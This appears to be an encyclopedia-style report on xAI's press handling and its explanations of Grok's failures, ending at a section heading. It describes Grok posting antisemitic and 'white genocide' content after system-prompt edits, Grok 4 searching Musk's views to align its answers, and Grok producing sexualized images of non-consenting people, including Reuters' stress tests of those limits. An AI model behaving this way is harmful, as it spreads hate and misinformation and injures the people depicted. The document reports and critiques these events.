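# xAI's press relations and its public statements about Grok and AI risk

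## How xAI answers journalists

xAI is the artificial intelligence company of Elon Musk, who also runs the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX. Musk founded it in July 2023 as an alternative to the AI developers OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Teslarati, a news site that follows Musk's businesses. Its main product is Grok, a chatbot that people can use in its own app or on X, the social network that Musk bought in 2022, when it was still called Twitter. A user of X who doubts a post can tag the account @grok and ask whether the post is accurate. The chatbot then replies in public, often in under 450 characters, as PolitiFact, a fact-checking site, describes. xAI staff have also posted company statements from the same account, so a reader cannot always tell at a glance whether a person or the model wrote a given post.

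In March 2025 xAI merged with X, so one company owned both the chatbot and the network it posts on. SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026. The Washington Examiner reported the deal on 2 February, and Earthjustice, an environmental law group, cited an estimate of $1.25 trillion for the combined company. SpaceX listed its shares in June 2026. TechYes' *X ai* (2026), a copy of The Verge's running coverage, gave the date as 12 June and said SpaceX reportedly hoped to raise $75 billion. The AI business was by then called SpaceXAI, and in early October Musk renamed it SpaceXSI. Chu (2026), in *Elon Musk rebrands SpaceXAI following Trump directive*, tied the change to President Trump's call for the term "Super Intelligence". Recent lawsuits name SpaceX Super Intelligence Corp., but xAI is still the simplest name for the company at every stage.

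### Tesla and Twitter

Before xAI existed, Musk had already dissolved Tesla's press department, in 2020, and cut Twitter's soon after he bought the company, according to *Elon Musk's secret PR machine at X* (Robison, 2023). In March 2023 he announced that Twitter's press address would answer every email with a poop emoji. CBS reporters tested the address the next morning for *Twitter's press email is automatically "pooping" on the media* (CBS News), and *Elon Musk's Twitter now responds to all journalist requests* (Pringle, 2023) reported the same policy in Fortune that day. Robison, who covered the company, got the emoji even when she only wanted to check a fact.

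Linda Yaccarino became chief executive in June 2023, and the text changed to "We'll get back to you soon." By Robison's account, nobody did.

X no longer answered reporters' questions, but it still pitched them good news. On 30 September 2023, its "business operations" department emailed reporters at Bloomberg, The Verge, Fortune and elsewhere about a partnership with Paris Hilton, under embargo until 11:30 a.m. on 2 October. Joe Benarroch, who had run communications teams at Facebook and NBC, led this work. Robison suspected that the outreach was more Yaccarino's idea than Musk's, since Yaccarino had advertisers to win back and had just given a disastrous conference interview.

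### xAI before the automatic reply

xAI started out in much the same way. In February 2025 users of X noticed a new line in Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions that a company gives a chatbot before any user's message. The line told Grok to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI engineer, explained on X that a former OpenAI employee had made the change without having "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet", and that the company had removed the line once people pointed it out. Fortune (2025) also wrote to xAI and got no immediate answer, though it had written outside normal working hours. In September, Grok told users that the video of the killing of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk was a "meme edit". Again neither X nor xAI immediately responded, according to Engadget's *Grok claimed the Charlie Kirk assassination video was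 a 'meme edit'*.

The clearest exception came from Memphis, Tennessee, where xAI had built a supercomputer and ran gas turbines that critics blamed for pollution. On 2 July 2025, Katie Miller emailed reporters from an xAI address to announce that the county health department had granted a permit for the turbines. Miller had advised Musk at the Department of Government Efficiency, his cost-cutting project in the Trump administration, and had left the White House at the end of May. Her email included a company statement promising that the site would be "the lowest emitting of its kind in the country." At least one earlier email, from late June, pointed reporters to a study for the city that had found no dangerous pollutant levels near the site.

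Mathews (2025), in *Katie Miller—who left Trump's White House with Elon Musk—surfaces at xAI*, reported both emails and called such contact rare. xAI had repeatedly ignored reporters' questions about its operations in Memphis, including Fortune's own, and Miller did not immediately answer Mathews's questions about her job. This repeated the pattern under Benarroch, when xAI wrote to the press if it had a favorable permit or study to share. It is unclear how long Miller kept sending such emails, or whether anyone took over from her.

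On 8 January 2026, a Memphis television news crew attended the ribbon-cutting for xAI's new data center in Southaven, just over the Mississippi border. The same day, someone who appeared to be on xAI's security team showed the reporter a photo of her and her photographer on a public street near the company's power plant and told her not to film there, according to the Daily Memphian's *With Musk's Mississippi turbines, controversy meets innovation* (2026).

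### "Legacy Media Lies"

By late October 2025, xAI had begun replying to reporters who wrote to it, each time with the same three words. The published cases span about three months.

- 28 October 2025: Fortune asked about Grokipedia, xAI's AI-written encyclopedia, which Musk had promoted as a less biased rival to Wikipedia and which cited Wikipedia at the end of many articles. The answer was "Legacy Media lies." Paoli (2025), in *Elon Musk's 'Grokipedia' cites Wikipedia as a source*, called it "seemingly automatic". No earlier use has surfaced.
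- 13 November 2025: Reuters asked about a CNBC report that xAI was raising $15 billion, and received "Legacy Media Lies", according to Reuters' *Elon Musk says report on xAI's $15 billion fundraise is 'false'* (2025).
- Mid-December 2025: AFP asked about Grok's errors after the mass shooting at Bondi Beach in Sydney. Grok had taken a picture of Ahmed, the man who tackled a gunman, for one of an Israeli hostage, and had placed footage of the attack in a cyclone. AFP's *Grok spews misinformation about deadly Australia shooting* (2025) has the same reply.
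- The same week: Information Age, an Australian technology publication, asked how those errors could have happened. It got the three words too.
- Early January 2026: Reuters and AFP asked about sexualized images of children that Grok had produced. The Present Age's *Grok Can't Apologize. Grok Isn't Sentient* has Reuters receiving the reply, and IO+'s *xAI's 'Legacy Media Lies' collides with the European rule of law* (2026) has AFP receiving it.
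- 3 February 2026: nine Reuters reporters had tested whether Grok would still sexualize photos of people who did not consent, as Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk's Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026) describes. They sent detailed questions. xAI "repeatedly" sent back the same words, according to the Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images*, which carried the Reuters text.

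The outlets mostly inferred that the email was automated, and they were very likely right, since questions about a funding round and about a mass shooting drew identical wording. For the same reason, the reply was not a denial of any particular claim. Information Age had only asked for an explanation of mistakes that Grok's own users had already spotted and corrected, and had made no allegation. "Legacy Media Lies" was therefore not a statement of xAI's position on the Bondi Beach errors or on the images.

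The emails reporters received show what xAI sent and roughly when, but not who wrote the three words or whether Musk approved them. They also leave out anything people at the company told reporters in private. Some of them probably did talk, since Bloomberg's 2025 report on xAI's spending relied on people familiar with the matter, as Teslarati noted. The list also depends on what editors chose to print, and some outlets may have received the email but written that xAI "did not respond".

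That last problem makes it hard to say when the reply stopped. The final published use appeared one day after SpaceX bought xAI, and Reuters may well have received the emails before the sale. Later reports describe no response. The Mississippi Free Press said in an article from after 24 February that it had asked xAI several times about its turbines in Southaven and had not heard back. In November 2026, five months after the share listing, Virginia and Oregon sued over Grok's sexualized images. SpaceX did not immediately respond to Reuters, whose report Claims Journal ran as *Virginia, Oregon Sue Musk's SpaceX* (2026). X's safety team posted a statement on X that day blaming users who had worked "aggressively to circumvent our safeguards", but the statement did not directly address the lawsuits.

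This evidence suggests the automatic reply ended at about the time of the purchase, and no published case shows it in use after the listing. It is not known whether SpaceX switched it off. The company does give fuller answers when it has to. That same month, it filed a defense in a British lawmaker's lawsuit over Grok images, according to Claims Journal's *Musk's SpaceXSI Denies Liability in UK Lawmaker's Over Grok Images Suit* (2026).

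### Musk's case for going direct

Musk has often explained why he bypasses the press, mostly on X. In April 2023 he joked that Twitter needed a "VP of Propaganda … errr I mean Public Relations!" Robison also quotes him as saying that he "almost never reads legacy news anymore" and that the future belongs to "citizen journalism". By early 2025 he was posting that X "is the best source of news" and that its users "are the media now", according to the Columbia Journalism Review.

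That February he also posted a screenshot in which Grok called The Information, a technology news site, "garbage" and praised X in contrast: "No middlemen, no spin—just the facts as they happen." The words are the chatbot's, but Musk chose to publish them, and they put his position about as clearly as anything he has written himself. (NBC News tried to reproduce the answer, and Grok repeatedly called The Information well regarded.)

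The argument is that reporters distort what a company tells them, and that a company with its own network can reach the public without them. xAI also built this distrust into Grok. Musk complained that Grok was "parroting legacy media", and in July 2025 xAI changed the system prompt so that Grok would assume some information from the media was biased (Fortune, 2025).

The February 2025 episode partly supports this. xAI had left Grok's system prompt open to inspection, users found the bad instruction, and an engineer publicly explained what had happened. Babuschkin said "the system is working as it should", which was more or less true on that occasion. A press officer would not have improved much on this response, though a reporter might have asked how one employee could make such a change alone.

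The claim that X can replace reporters is much weaker. Since 2024 X had carried news summaries that Grok wrote from popular posts. Some falsely reported that India's prime minister had been ejected from his country's government, or that the basketball player Klay Thompson had vandalized houses with bricks, a story that apparently came from a joke. Grok also relies on the press. When Marina Adami of the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism asked Grok-2, an earlier version, about the upcoming German elections, most of the sources it cited were official websites or mainstream news organizations. CJR describes both the summaries and Adami's study.

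Another problem with posts is that the person posting doesn't have to take follow-up questions. When CNBC reported the $15 billion funding round in November 2025, Musk wrote on X that the story was "false". Teslarati, which is not hostile to Musk, pointed out that he did not say whether all of it was false or only part. xAI later announced a $20 billion Series E (its fifth lettered round of financing), and The Decoder reported that the original target had been $15 billion. CNBC had also described the $15 billion as a Series E. Musk's denial may still have been correct in some narrow sense, for instance if investors had not yet committed the money or if CNBC had the breakdown wrong. A follow-up question could have settled this, but the only other reply journalists could get was "Legacy Media Lies".

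Musk had responded to Bloomberg in the same way earlier in 2025. Bloomberg reported that xAI was spending $1 billion a month, expected to lose $13 billion over the year, and by the first quarter had only $4 billion left of the $14 billion it had raised since 2023. xAI did not comment, and Musk answered that "Bloomberg is talking nonsense" without giving any figures of his own.

Press officers dodge questions too, and a "no comment" would have told Bloomberg's readers no more than that. But when a spokesperson declines to answer a specific question, a reporter can print the refusal. Musk can choose which part of a story to answer. In June 2026 The Verge called him a "killer" over cuts to foreign aid, and he replied on X that if he were one, The Verge's staff "would have been dead long ago", according to *Elon Musk Says He's Not a Killer* (Novak, 2026). His joke did not address the article's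 argument about the cuts. Nilay Patel, The Verge's editor-in-chief, thanked him for the publicity and posted a free link to the piece.

IO+, a Dutch technology site, called the automatic reply "a display of contempt for the checks and balances of democracy". It also expected xAI to lose investors' trust over such conduct, but the $20 billion round gives little reason to think so. The effect on news coverage is clearer. In January 2026, when reporters asked about sexualized images, xAI gave them no statement from any person, and several newsrooms quoted Grok instead, under headlines in which the chatbot apologized. The Present Age and Techdirt's *Journalistic Malpractice* (2026) objected to those headlines because a language model cannot admit to anything. It produces text in response to a prompt, so an apology from Grok is neither an admission of wrongdoing by anyone at xAI nor a commitment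 to fix the problem.

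## How xAI explained Grok's racist and antisemitic posts

xAI rarely answered reporters in 2025, but it did publicly explain several of Grok's worst failures. It did so on X, in February, May and July, and each time it blamed an instruction that, by its own account, Grok should never have received. Outsiders could check parts of these explanations because xAI let people read Grok's system prompt and, from May, published it.

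### February: an employee from OpenAI

The February instruction to ignore sources saying that Musk or Trump spread misinformation was not racist, but xAI handled it much as it handled the later cases. Users found the line within about a week of Grok 3's release. Babuschkin, a cofounder and engineer, replied from his own account. He pointed to a colleague who had come from OpenAI and wrote that this person had acted "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation" and that "Elon was not involved at any point" (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*). Babuschkin does not seem to have promised any new check on who could edit the prompt.

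Users could read the instruction and later see that it had been removed, but they had to rely on Babuschkin's account of who wrote it and his claim that Musk had no part in it. In the post about the missing confirmation, since deleted, Babuschkin also wrote that xAI left its prompts unprotected because "users should be able to see what it is we're asking Grok to do", according to Simon Willison, an independent AI researcher.

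### May: an "unauthorized modification"

On 14 May 2025, Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated replies. When one user asked how many times HBO had changed its name, Grok answered briefly and then went on about white genocide and the chant "kill the Boer" (Chopra, 2025, *Musk's xAI blames 'unauthorized' tweak for 'white genocide' posts*). Another user asked about a baseball pitcher's pay and got an answer that didn't mention baseball (Czopek, 2025, *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*). There is no evidence of organized killings of white farmers in South Africa, though Musk had been promoting the idea of a white genocide there around that time.

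The company replied on 15 May from its own account, @xai. It dated the change to about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, according to Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts* (2025). Someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt, which directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, and had got around the review that such changes normally went through. xAI did not say who. It promised three safeguards, which Arab News' *Elon Musk’s AI company says Grok chatbot focus on South Africa’s racial* and Chopra list:

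- It would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, so that the public could comment on every change.
- It would add checks so that employees could not modify the prompt without review.
- It would set up a monitoring team that worked around the clock.

The stated cause is believable, since a clumsy line added to every request would probably produce answers like the one about HBO that turned to South African politics. One of Grok's replies to a user included the claim that its "creators at xAI" had instructed it to raise the subject, though a chatbot's account of its own workings is weak evidence. But xAI described the inserted line without quoting it, and opened the GitHub repository only after removing the line. If both of xAI's explanations are true, then twice in three months an employee acting alone was able to change Grok's prompt.

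The same week, Grok wrote that it was "skeptical" of the figure of six million Jews killed in the Holocaust. It is unclear whether the same modification caused the statement.

### July: from "improved" to an apology

In June a user of X objected to Grok's answer that right-wing violence in America "tends to be more deadly", a claim that several studies support. The exchange led Musk to complain about "legacy media" and promise to fix Grok, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*. On 21 June he asked users for statements that were "politically incorrect, but nonetheless factually true", which xAI would use to train Grok. Czopek found that some of the replies were plainly false, such as the claim that secondhand smoke does not exist.

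On Friday 4 July, Musk announced, "We have improved @Grok significantly." Ha (2025) noted in *'Improved' Grok criticizes Democrats and Hollywood's 'Jewish executives'* that he didn't say how. Around that weekend, xAI added the line about media bias to the published system prompt, along with one telling Grok not to "shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", provided it could substantiate them. The Decoder reported that the "politically incorrect" line was in place by Sunday 6 July, but a programmer interviewed in *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) dated the change to Monday.

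For hours on Tuesday 8 July, Grok praised Adolf Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler", and linked Jewish surnames to "anti-white hate". Jewish Insider reported that it also gave detailed suggestions for breaking into a user's house and sexually assaulting him.

At about 7 p.m. Eastern time that day, a post on the @grok account said that "we" were "actively working to remove the inappropriate posts" and that xAI had acted "to ban hate speech before Grok posts on X". By the company's later timeline, it had switched off Grok's replies some 45 minutes earlier, so a person very likely wrote this. xAI also took the "politically incorrect" line out of the prompt that day, according to Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025). When PolitiFact asked xAI what it was doing about hate speech, it got no response at all. (The automatic reply came months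 later.)

Musk gave his own explanation on 9 July, writing that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and "too eager to please and be manipulated". xAI released Grok 4 the same day.

The full apology appeared as an unsigned thread on the @grok account, which began "We deeply apologize for the horrific behavior that many experienced". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) dates it to late Friday, 11 July, and AFP's *xAI apologizes for Grok's offensive posts* (2025) to Saturday, 12 July, possibly because of time zones. Reporters took the thread for a company statement. They were right to, because xAI's head of legal affairs repeated its account under her own name in August. The later "apology" over sexualized images was different, because Grok wrote it when a user prompted it to.

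### The technical account

When someone tags @grok, the language model receives more than that person's post. xAI's software first puts together a longer text, which includes standing instructions and the conversation so far, and passes it to the model. xAI said the fault was in this software, "upstream" of the model. A full copy of the thread, which the Dutch page *groks instructies* reposted, gives this sequence:

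1. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, xAI updated the upstream code.
2. The update triggered an "unintended action". The software started to append a block of "deprecated" instructions, meaning old ones that xAI had retired without deleting.
3. These instructions told Grok to be "maximally based", to reflect the tone and language of the post it was answering, and to reply "just like a human". ("Based" is slang for being true to oneself, and the far right has taken it up.)
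4. Grok then gave more weight to fitting in with a thread than to answering responsibly. If users had already posted hate speech there, Grok reinforced it.
5. xAI noticed on the morning of 8 July, investigated, and disabled Grok's replies on X at about 3:13 p.m.

To find out which instructions had caused the posts, xAI ran ablations, tests in which engineers remove parts of a system and see whether the behavior changes. It identified three: the lines about reflecting a post's tone and replying like a human, and a line describing Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". xAI then deleted the whole block of instructions, replayed the threads that had triggered the posts, and added monitoring and pre-release checks. It also promised to publish the new @grok prompt.

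The times fit, since 11 p.m. to 3:13 p.m. is just over the 16 hours xAI gave. In the thread, xAI also describes at length the tests it normally runs before changing @grok, but doesn't say whether this update went through them. Nor does it mention the monitoring team it promised in May. If xAI noticed the posts in the morning, it left Grok running for at least three more hours.

xAI's explanation is also in some tension with its first statement. On 8 July the company wrote that users' reports helped it "update the model where training could be improved", but four days later it said the model and its training had nothing to do with the posts. The first statement was probably boilerplate written in a hurry.

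### Comparing the published prompts

The repository that xAI opened in May made it possible to compare the blamed instructions with what the company had shown the public.

| Instruction | In the published prompt? | What xAI did about it in July |
|---|---|---|
| "You do not blindly defer to mainstream authority or media" | Yes, in May | Deleted it with the old block, but did not blame it |
| "you are not afraid to offend people who are politically correct" | No, according to Willison | Blamed it and deleted it |
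| "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect" | Yes, from about 6 July | Removed it on 8 July, did not mention it in the apology, and restored it by 15 July |

The May line is good evidence for xAI's account, because it shows that at least part of the "deprecated" block was old prompt text. The second line's origin is less clear. xAI may have used it before the repository existed, which would fit the word "deprecated", or it may have run instructions that it never published. The line's wording isn't entirely reliable either, because the thread gives it as both "You tell like it is" and "You tell it like it is".

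Before the apology, Willison had guessed, reasonably given the timing, that the newly published lines caused the posts. xAI restored the "politically incorrect" line within a week, which suggests that it sincerely believed otherwise. However, the old block was appended to the instructions Grok was already receiving, and xAI never said whether its ablations included the new lines, so the two sets of instructions could have worked together.

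Using the published history of Grok's system prompts, The New York Times asked Grok 41 political questions from NORC, a research center at the University of Chicago, under prompts from different dates. By 11 July the edits had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half of the questions, though it still leaned left on abortion and discrimination, according to The Decoder's summary. A version for businesses that ran without these prompts gave much more neutral answers. The results contradict xAI's statements about political neutrality, but they also support the company's claim that instructions alone can greatly change what Grok writes.

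xAI deserves credit for this. In November 2025, Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) found that xAI and Anthropic published system prompts for their chatbots, while OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta did not. A comparable failure at one of those three would have left outsiders with much less to compare. The weakness was that xAI updated the repository by hand. Willison called that process "clearly not adequate for the job" and suggested that new prompts should appear there automatically.

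xAI published Grok's prompts, but only xAI had the upstream code, the logs and the ablation results. Its account can't establish that the update was an accident, that the old lines had been out of use until 7 July, or that its engineers examined the model as closely as the instructions. A company investigating itself also has a reason to stop at a cause that is small and already fixed.

### Objections to the July account

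TechCrunch's *xAI and Grok apologize for ‘horrific behavior’* (2025) quotes the historian Angus Johnston, who called the explanations from xAI and Musk "easily falsified". He wrote that one of the most widely shared antisemitic exchanges "was initiated by Grok with no previous bigoted posting in the thread", and that several users had argued with Grok to no avail. Engadget also reported that some of the Nazi references came unprompted. The best-known exchange followed a hateful post, in which an account under the name Cindy Steinberg called children who died in a Texas flood "future fascists", but according to published accounts, Grok itself made an issue of the Jewish surname.

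This mostly refutes Musk's account, in which users manipulated a compliant chatbot. It is weaker evidence against the account in xAI's thread, which said the old instructions also made Grok ignore its "core values" in order to be engaging. A line about not being afraid to offend could do that even in a conversation with no bigotry in it. But xAI's first explanation was that Grok echoed extremist users, which cannot explain a post that Grok started.

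The dates are a bigger problem for xAI's explanation. Ha's report on the "Jewish executives" reply came out on 6 July, more than a day before the update that xAI blamed. A user had asked Grok a leading question about whether a particular group ran Hollywood and injected "subversive themes", and Grok said yes and repeated the old conspiracy theory about Jews, according to The Algemeiner's *Elon Musk’s Grok Chatbot Promoted Antisemitic Conspiracy Trope After New Upgrade*. The deprecated code wasn't running yet, so something else produced that answer, either the weekend's prompt edits or one of the improvements that Musk had announced without describing. xAI limited its apology to 8 July, and its account may be correct for that day, but it doesn't explain the earlier reply.

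xAI also said the failure was "independent of the underlying language model". The programmer Ian Bicking, whom Willison quotes, thought it credulous to blame a system prompt, since he believed such a tweak could not push other models into Nazism. Willison thought that even if the prompt had unlocked the behavior, this pointed to "a much looser approach to model safety". Bicking offered no test of his claim, and earlier that year the Anti-Defamation League, a group that campaigns against antisemitism, had found "concerning" antisemitic bias in models from Meta and Google, though this fell far short of praising Hitler. The sensible reading is that the instructions set off the episode and the model's training left it able to respond as it did, so xAI's statement is true only of what set it off.

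That weekend a user complained that Grok's answers still attributed climate change to humans, among other things. Musk replied that when he tried to make Grok less "woke", it flipped too easily to "mechahitler", according to Techdirt's *Twitter Is Dead, X Is Elon’s Personal Propaganda Platform* (2025). His reply seems to describe a continuing difficulty in tuning Grok, which is hard to reconcile with the explanation that one stray piece of old code caused the posts.

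### Grok 4 and Musk's opinions

The apology did not mention that Grok 4 sometimes looked up Musk's views before answering questions on controversial subjects, a behavior discovered the same week. In *Grok*, Willison (2025) describes reproducing it on his first attempt with a paid account. He asked Grok whom it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians and demanded a one-word answer. Grok searched X for Musk's posts, wrote that Musk's stance "could provide context, given his influence", and replied "Israel". Results varied between runs, and another user saw Grok search for its own earlier statements and answer "Palestine". When Willison changed "who do you" to "who should one", Grok gave a long comparison of both sides.

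Techdirt took Grok 4's searches for Musk's views as proof that Musk deliberately controlled it. Willison thought the searches were probably unintended, and his evidence is better because Grok readily recited its system prompt, which had no instruction to consult Musk. He guessed that Grok 4 "knows" that xAI built it and that Musk owns xAI, so it looks up Musk's views when someone demands an opinion.

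On 15 July xAI gave nearly the same explanation. It wrote that the model reasoned that as an AI it had no opinion, then searched for what xAI or Musk had said "to align itself with the company". xAI added a line to the published prompt requiring answers to come from Grok's "independent analysis". It fixed a related fault at the same time. When asked for its surname, which it does not have, Grok 4 had searched the web and picked up a viral meme in which it called itself "MechaHitler".

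These searches show that Grok could take on a slant nobody had written into its instructions, which is a reason to doubt that the prompt alone explains the 8 July posts. They don't refute the apology, because Grok 4 came out after those posts. xAI's explanation of the searches was also the best supported of any it gave that year, since outsiders had reproduced the behavior, read the model's reasoning and seen the prompt before and after the fix.

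### Letters from Congress

Members of Congress sent Musk two letters about the July posts, and xAI responded to them very differently. House members led by Tom Suozzi, Don Bacon and Josh Gottheimer sent the first on 10 July. They asked what xAI had recently changed in Grok, why, and what result it had intended. They also asked why an observer should not conclude that the posts reflected Grok's training data and model weights, the numbers a model learns in training.

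Lily Lim, xAI's head of legal affairs, answered the House members in August. In the passages that Jewish Insider published, she repeated the apology's account and called the episode "a bug, plain and simple". She also issued a firmer denial, saying xAI had not altered the model's parameters, training data or fine-tuning in this incident. That addresses what changed on 7 July, but the House members had also asked what was already in the model. On this, Lim mainly described Grok as "designed to stick strongly to core beliefs of neutrality". The wording is odd because it resembles the deleted block, which had told Grok to "stick strongly to only your core beliefs of truth-seeking and neutrality". Suozzi said he was encouraged by "such [a] thorough response", and warned AI companies to watch for bigoted outputs.

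The second letter, dated 21 July, came from Senators Jacky Rosen and James Lankford and 14 other members. They treated the May Holocaust reply and the July posts as a pattern, and gave Musk until 11 August to answer five questions (Senator Hickenlooper's office, 2025). Among other things, they asked whether xAI had run its usual tests before the updates of 14 May and 4 July, whether those tests had shown any sign of antisemitism, and which of the checks promised in May it had put in place.

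Senator Rosen told a Senate hearing later that year that xAI had "failed to answer any of our questions", according to her office's *During Rosen Questioning, Trump Administration Refuses to Directly Commit*. No later reply has surfaced. xAI has therefore never publicly accounted for the review process it promised in May to repair, although by its own account another bad set of instructions got past that process in July.

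## What xAI said about sexualized images, and what tests and filings showed

In December 2025, xAI opened Grok's image generation and editing to all users of X, according to a Virginia lawsuit described in OPB's *Sexual images from Elon Musk's AI chatbot harmed consumers* (2026). Within weeks, users were replying to strangers' photos and asking Grok to undress the women and children in them, and Grok posted the results publicly. Malaysia and Indonesia announced temporary bans, and several other governments opened investigations.

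Outsiders could check more of xAI's statements this time than in 2025. Researchers counted the images, reporters tested Grok after the company announced new limits, and SpaceX, which by then owned xAI, had to describe the matter to investors.

### Posts by Grok and posts by people

Musk helped start the rush on 31 December by sharing a picture that Grok had made of him in a bikini and another that put a woman's undressed body on a SpaceX rocket. Interest in the editing tool took off that day, according to a New York Times analysis, *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026). Techdirt reported that over the next days he reposted other people's Grok pictures, including one in which a user mocked the complaints by having Grok put clothes on a scantily dressed woman.

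Around New Year, two of Grok's replies looked like admissions. One expressed regret for an image, made on 28 December, of two girls it estimated to be 12 to 16, and called this "a failure in safeguards". In the other, Grok wrote that it had "identified lapses in safeguards" and that a fix was urgently under way. CNBC reported that Grok was "urgently fixing" the problem, and Newsweek's headline described Grok as apologizing, according to The Present Age. Reuters also attributed the explanation to Grok in a headline it later changed.

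Grok wrote "a heartfelt apology note" because a user asked for one, but nobody at xAI had apologized. When another user asked for a defiant version, Grok wrote that people who could not handle "just pixels" should log off. Others had it rewrite the apology in the voice of Jar Jar Binks, a Star Wars character. Grok produced all of these on request, so none was a company statement.

Ars Technica's *xAI silent after Grok sexualized images of kids* (2026) reports that a search of the Grok, xAI, X Safety and Musk feeds found no official acknowledgement. Reuters emailed xAI on 2 January and got only the automatic reply (*Elon Musk's Grok AI faces scrutiny over sexualized images*, 2026). The promised fix had no visible effect by the following Tuesday, when Grok posted at least 90 images of women in swimsuits or various states of undress in under five minutes, according to a Wired count quoted by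 Techdirt. In February the security company Malwarebytes reported in *Grok continues producing sexualized images after promised fixes* (2026) that Grok was still producing sexualized images, although xAI had said it was fixing "lapses in safeguards".

People at the company did post during these weeks, but they mostly avoided the subject or held users responsible. In early January Musk warned on X that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. On 6 January Nikita Bier, X's head of product, announced record engagement on the site without mentioning the images. Two days later X restricted Grok's image creation to paying users.

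The main company statement came on 14 January. X said it had taken technical measures to stop "the Grok account" from editing "images of real people in revealing clothing such as bikinis", according to Bloomberg Law's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026). The restriction also applied to paying users. X promised to block such images in places where they were illegal, but did not name those places. It also said it had "zero tolerance" for child sexual exploitation and non-consensual nudity.

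Like the July 2025 apology, this statement came from people who could be held accountable for it, unlike the text that Grok wrote for a user, which a regulator could not sensibly have relied on. The British media regulator Ofcom called the changes "a welcome development", and Malaysia and the Philippines lifted their blocks on Grok. Virginia is now suing partly over the company's January statements.

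However, the promise that Bloomberg Law quoted covered only the Grok account that replies to people on X, although the article's headline referred to Grok in general. Conger and colleagues pointed out a week later that Grok's separate app and website still let users make sexual content in private.

### Counting the images

Conger and colleagues concluded that at least 41 percent of the images Grok posted between 31 December and 8 January, or 1.8 million, most likely were sexualized images of women. Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in that period, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before, according to Tweet Binder, a company that collects posts on X. The reporters ran two AI models on 525,000 images from 1 to 7 January. One model picked out images containing women, and the other judged whether those images were sexual. People checked a selection by hand.

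The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a group that researches online hate, also counted images of men and children. It took a random sample of 20,000 images that Grok produced between 29 December and 8 January and classed about 65 percent as sexualized, which implies a total of just over three million sexualized images. The sample included 101 sexualized images of children, from which the group estimated a total of more than 23,000.

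| | New York Times | Center for Countering Digital Hate |
|---|---|---|
| Images examined | 525,000 | 20,000, drawn at random |
| Who was counted | Women | Men, women and children |
| Share judged sexualized | At least 41% | About 65% |
| Estimated total | At least 1.8 million | Just over 3 million |

Sampling error hardly affects the estimate of three million, since chance would typically move the 65 percent figure by less than one percentage point in a random sample of 20,000. The figure for children is less certain because it rests on only 101 images, each standing for roughly 230 others. By the usual margin of error, the true total could be from about 19,000 to 28,000. That range doesn't account for mistakes about age, which is often hard to judge from a picture.

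The larger uncertainty is what counts as sexualized. The Center included anyone in underwear or swimwear, so a picture like the one of Musk in a bikini would count. The Times estimate was deliberately conservative, but the article gives no error rate for the two models. Neither count measured consent, and some users were presumably altering photos of themselves, so the figures are not counts of victims.

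Even so, if half of the images in the Times estimate were misclassified, Grok would still have posted 900,000 sexualized images of women in nine days. Both estimates also leave out everything people made in the app and on the website. Musk sued the Center in 2023 over its research into hate speech on X. A court dismissed the case, and his appeal was pending in January. Readers who distrust the Center can use the Times figure, which doesn't depend on the Center's sample.

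Around the same time, Musk said he knew of "literally zero" naked underage images made by Grok, according to a Reuters report carried by The Jerusalem Post. The Center's 101 images do not disprove this, because its definition covered children in underwear or swimwear and Musk spoke only of nakedness. Like his November denial about xAI's fundraising, this one may have been accurate as worded, but it left out most of what people were complaining about.

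### Testing Grok after the new limits

The January announcement could be tested, and nine Reuters reporters, six men and three women in the US and Britain, did so. They gave Grok clothed photos of themselves and one another and asked for sexualized or humiliating versions, often adding that the person had not agreed. Reuters' *Elon Musk's Grok still produces sexualised images at times* gives the results:

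- From 14 to 16 January, Grok produced sexualized images in 45 of 55 attempts. In 31 of the 45, the reporters had said that the person was particularly vulnerable, and in 17 they had said that the images would be used to degrade the person.
- On 27 and 28 January, it did so in 29 of 43 attempts.

The rate fell from 82 percent in the first round to 67 percent in the second, two weeks later. Reuters could not tell whether xAI had changed something, and with so few attempts, a drop of that size could well be chance. The first round began on the day of the announcement, so some of the measures may not have taken effect, but that does not explain the rate in the second round.

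Classification matters less here than in the two counts, because the reporters knew what they had asked for and could look at every result. But they chose the requests themselves, so 45 of 55 does not show how often Grok would have carried out such requests in general. They also did not ask for full nudity or explicit sex acts, so the test is evidence about whether Grok would sexualize people who object, but provides little evidence about whether it would still make the most serious illegal material.

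Reuters gave OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama requests identical or nearly identical to those it gave Grok, and all three declined every time. In the 24 attempts where Grok did not produce a sexualized image of the person, it called the request inappropriate only seven times. In other cases it gave a generic error, did not respond, or made a picture of someone else.

The Reuters test mostly does not show that xAI broke its promise. X had promised to restrict the public @grok account, and Reuters found that the account no longer produced the same flood of images. Whether X kept its promise about places where such images are illegal is more doubtful. At least one reporter in London got sexualized pictures of a colleague, and making such images without consent can lead to prosecution in Britain. But X had not said which countries it meant, and these pictures may not have broken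 the law.

In April, NBC News found that Grok was still publicly generating sexualized images, including some of actors and pop stars, according to The Jerusalem Post. This is worse for the company than the earlier evidence because the January limits were supposed to apply to what Grok did in public.

### What SpaceX told investors

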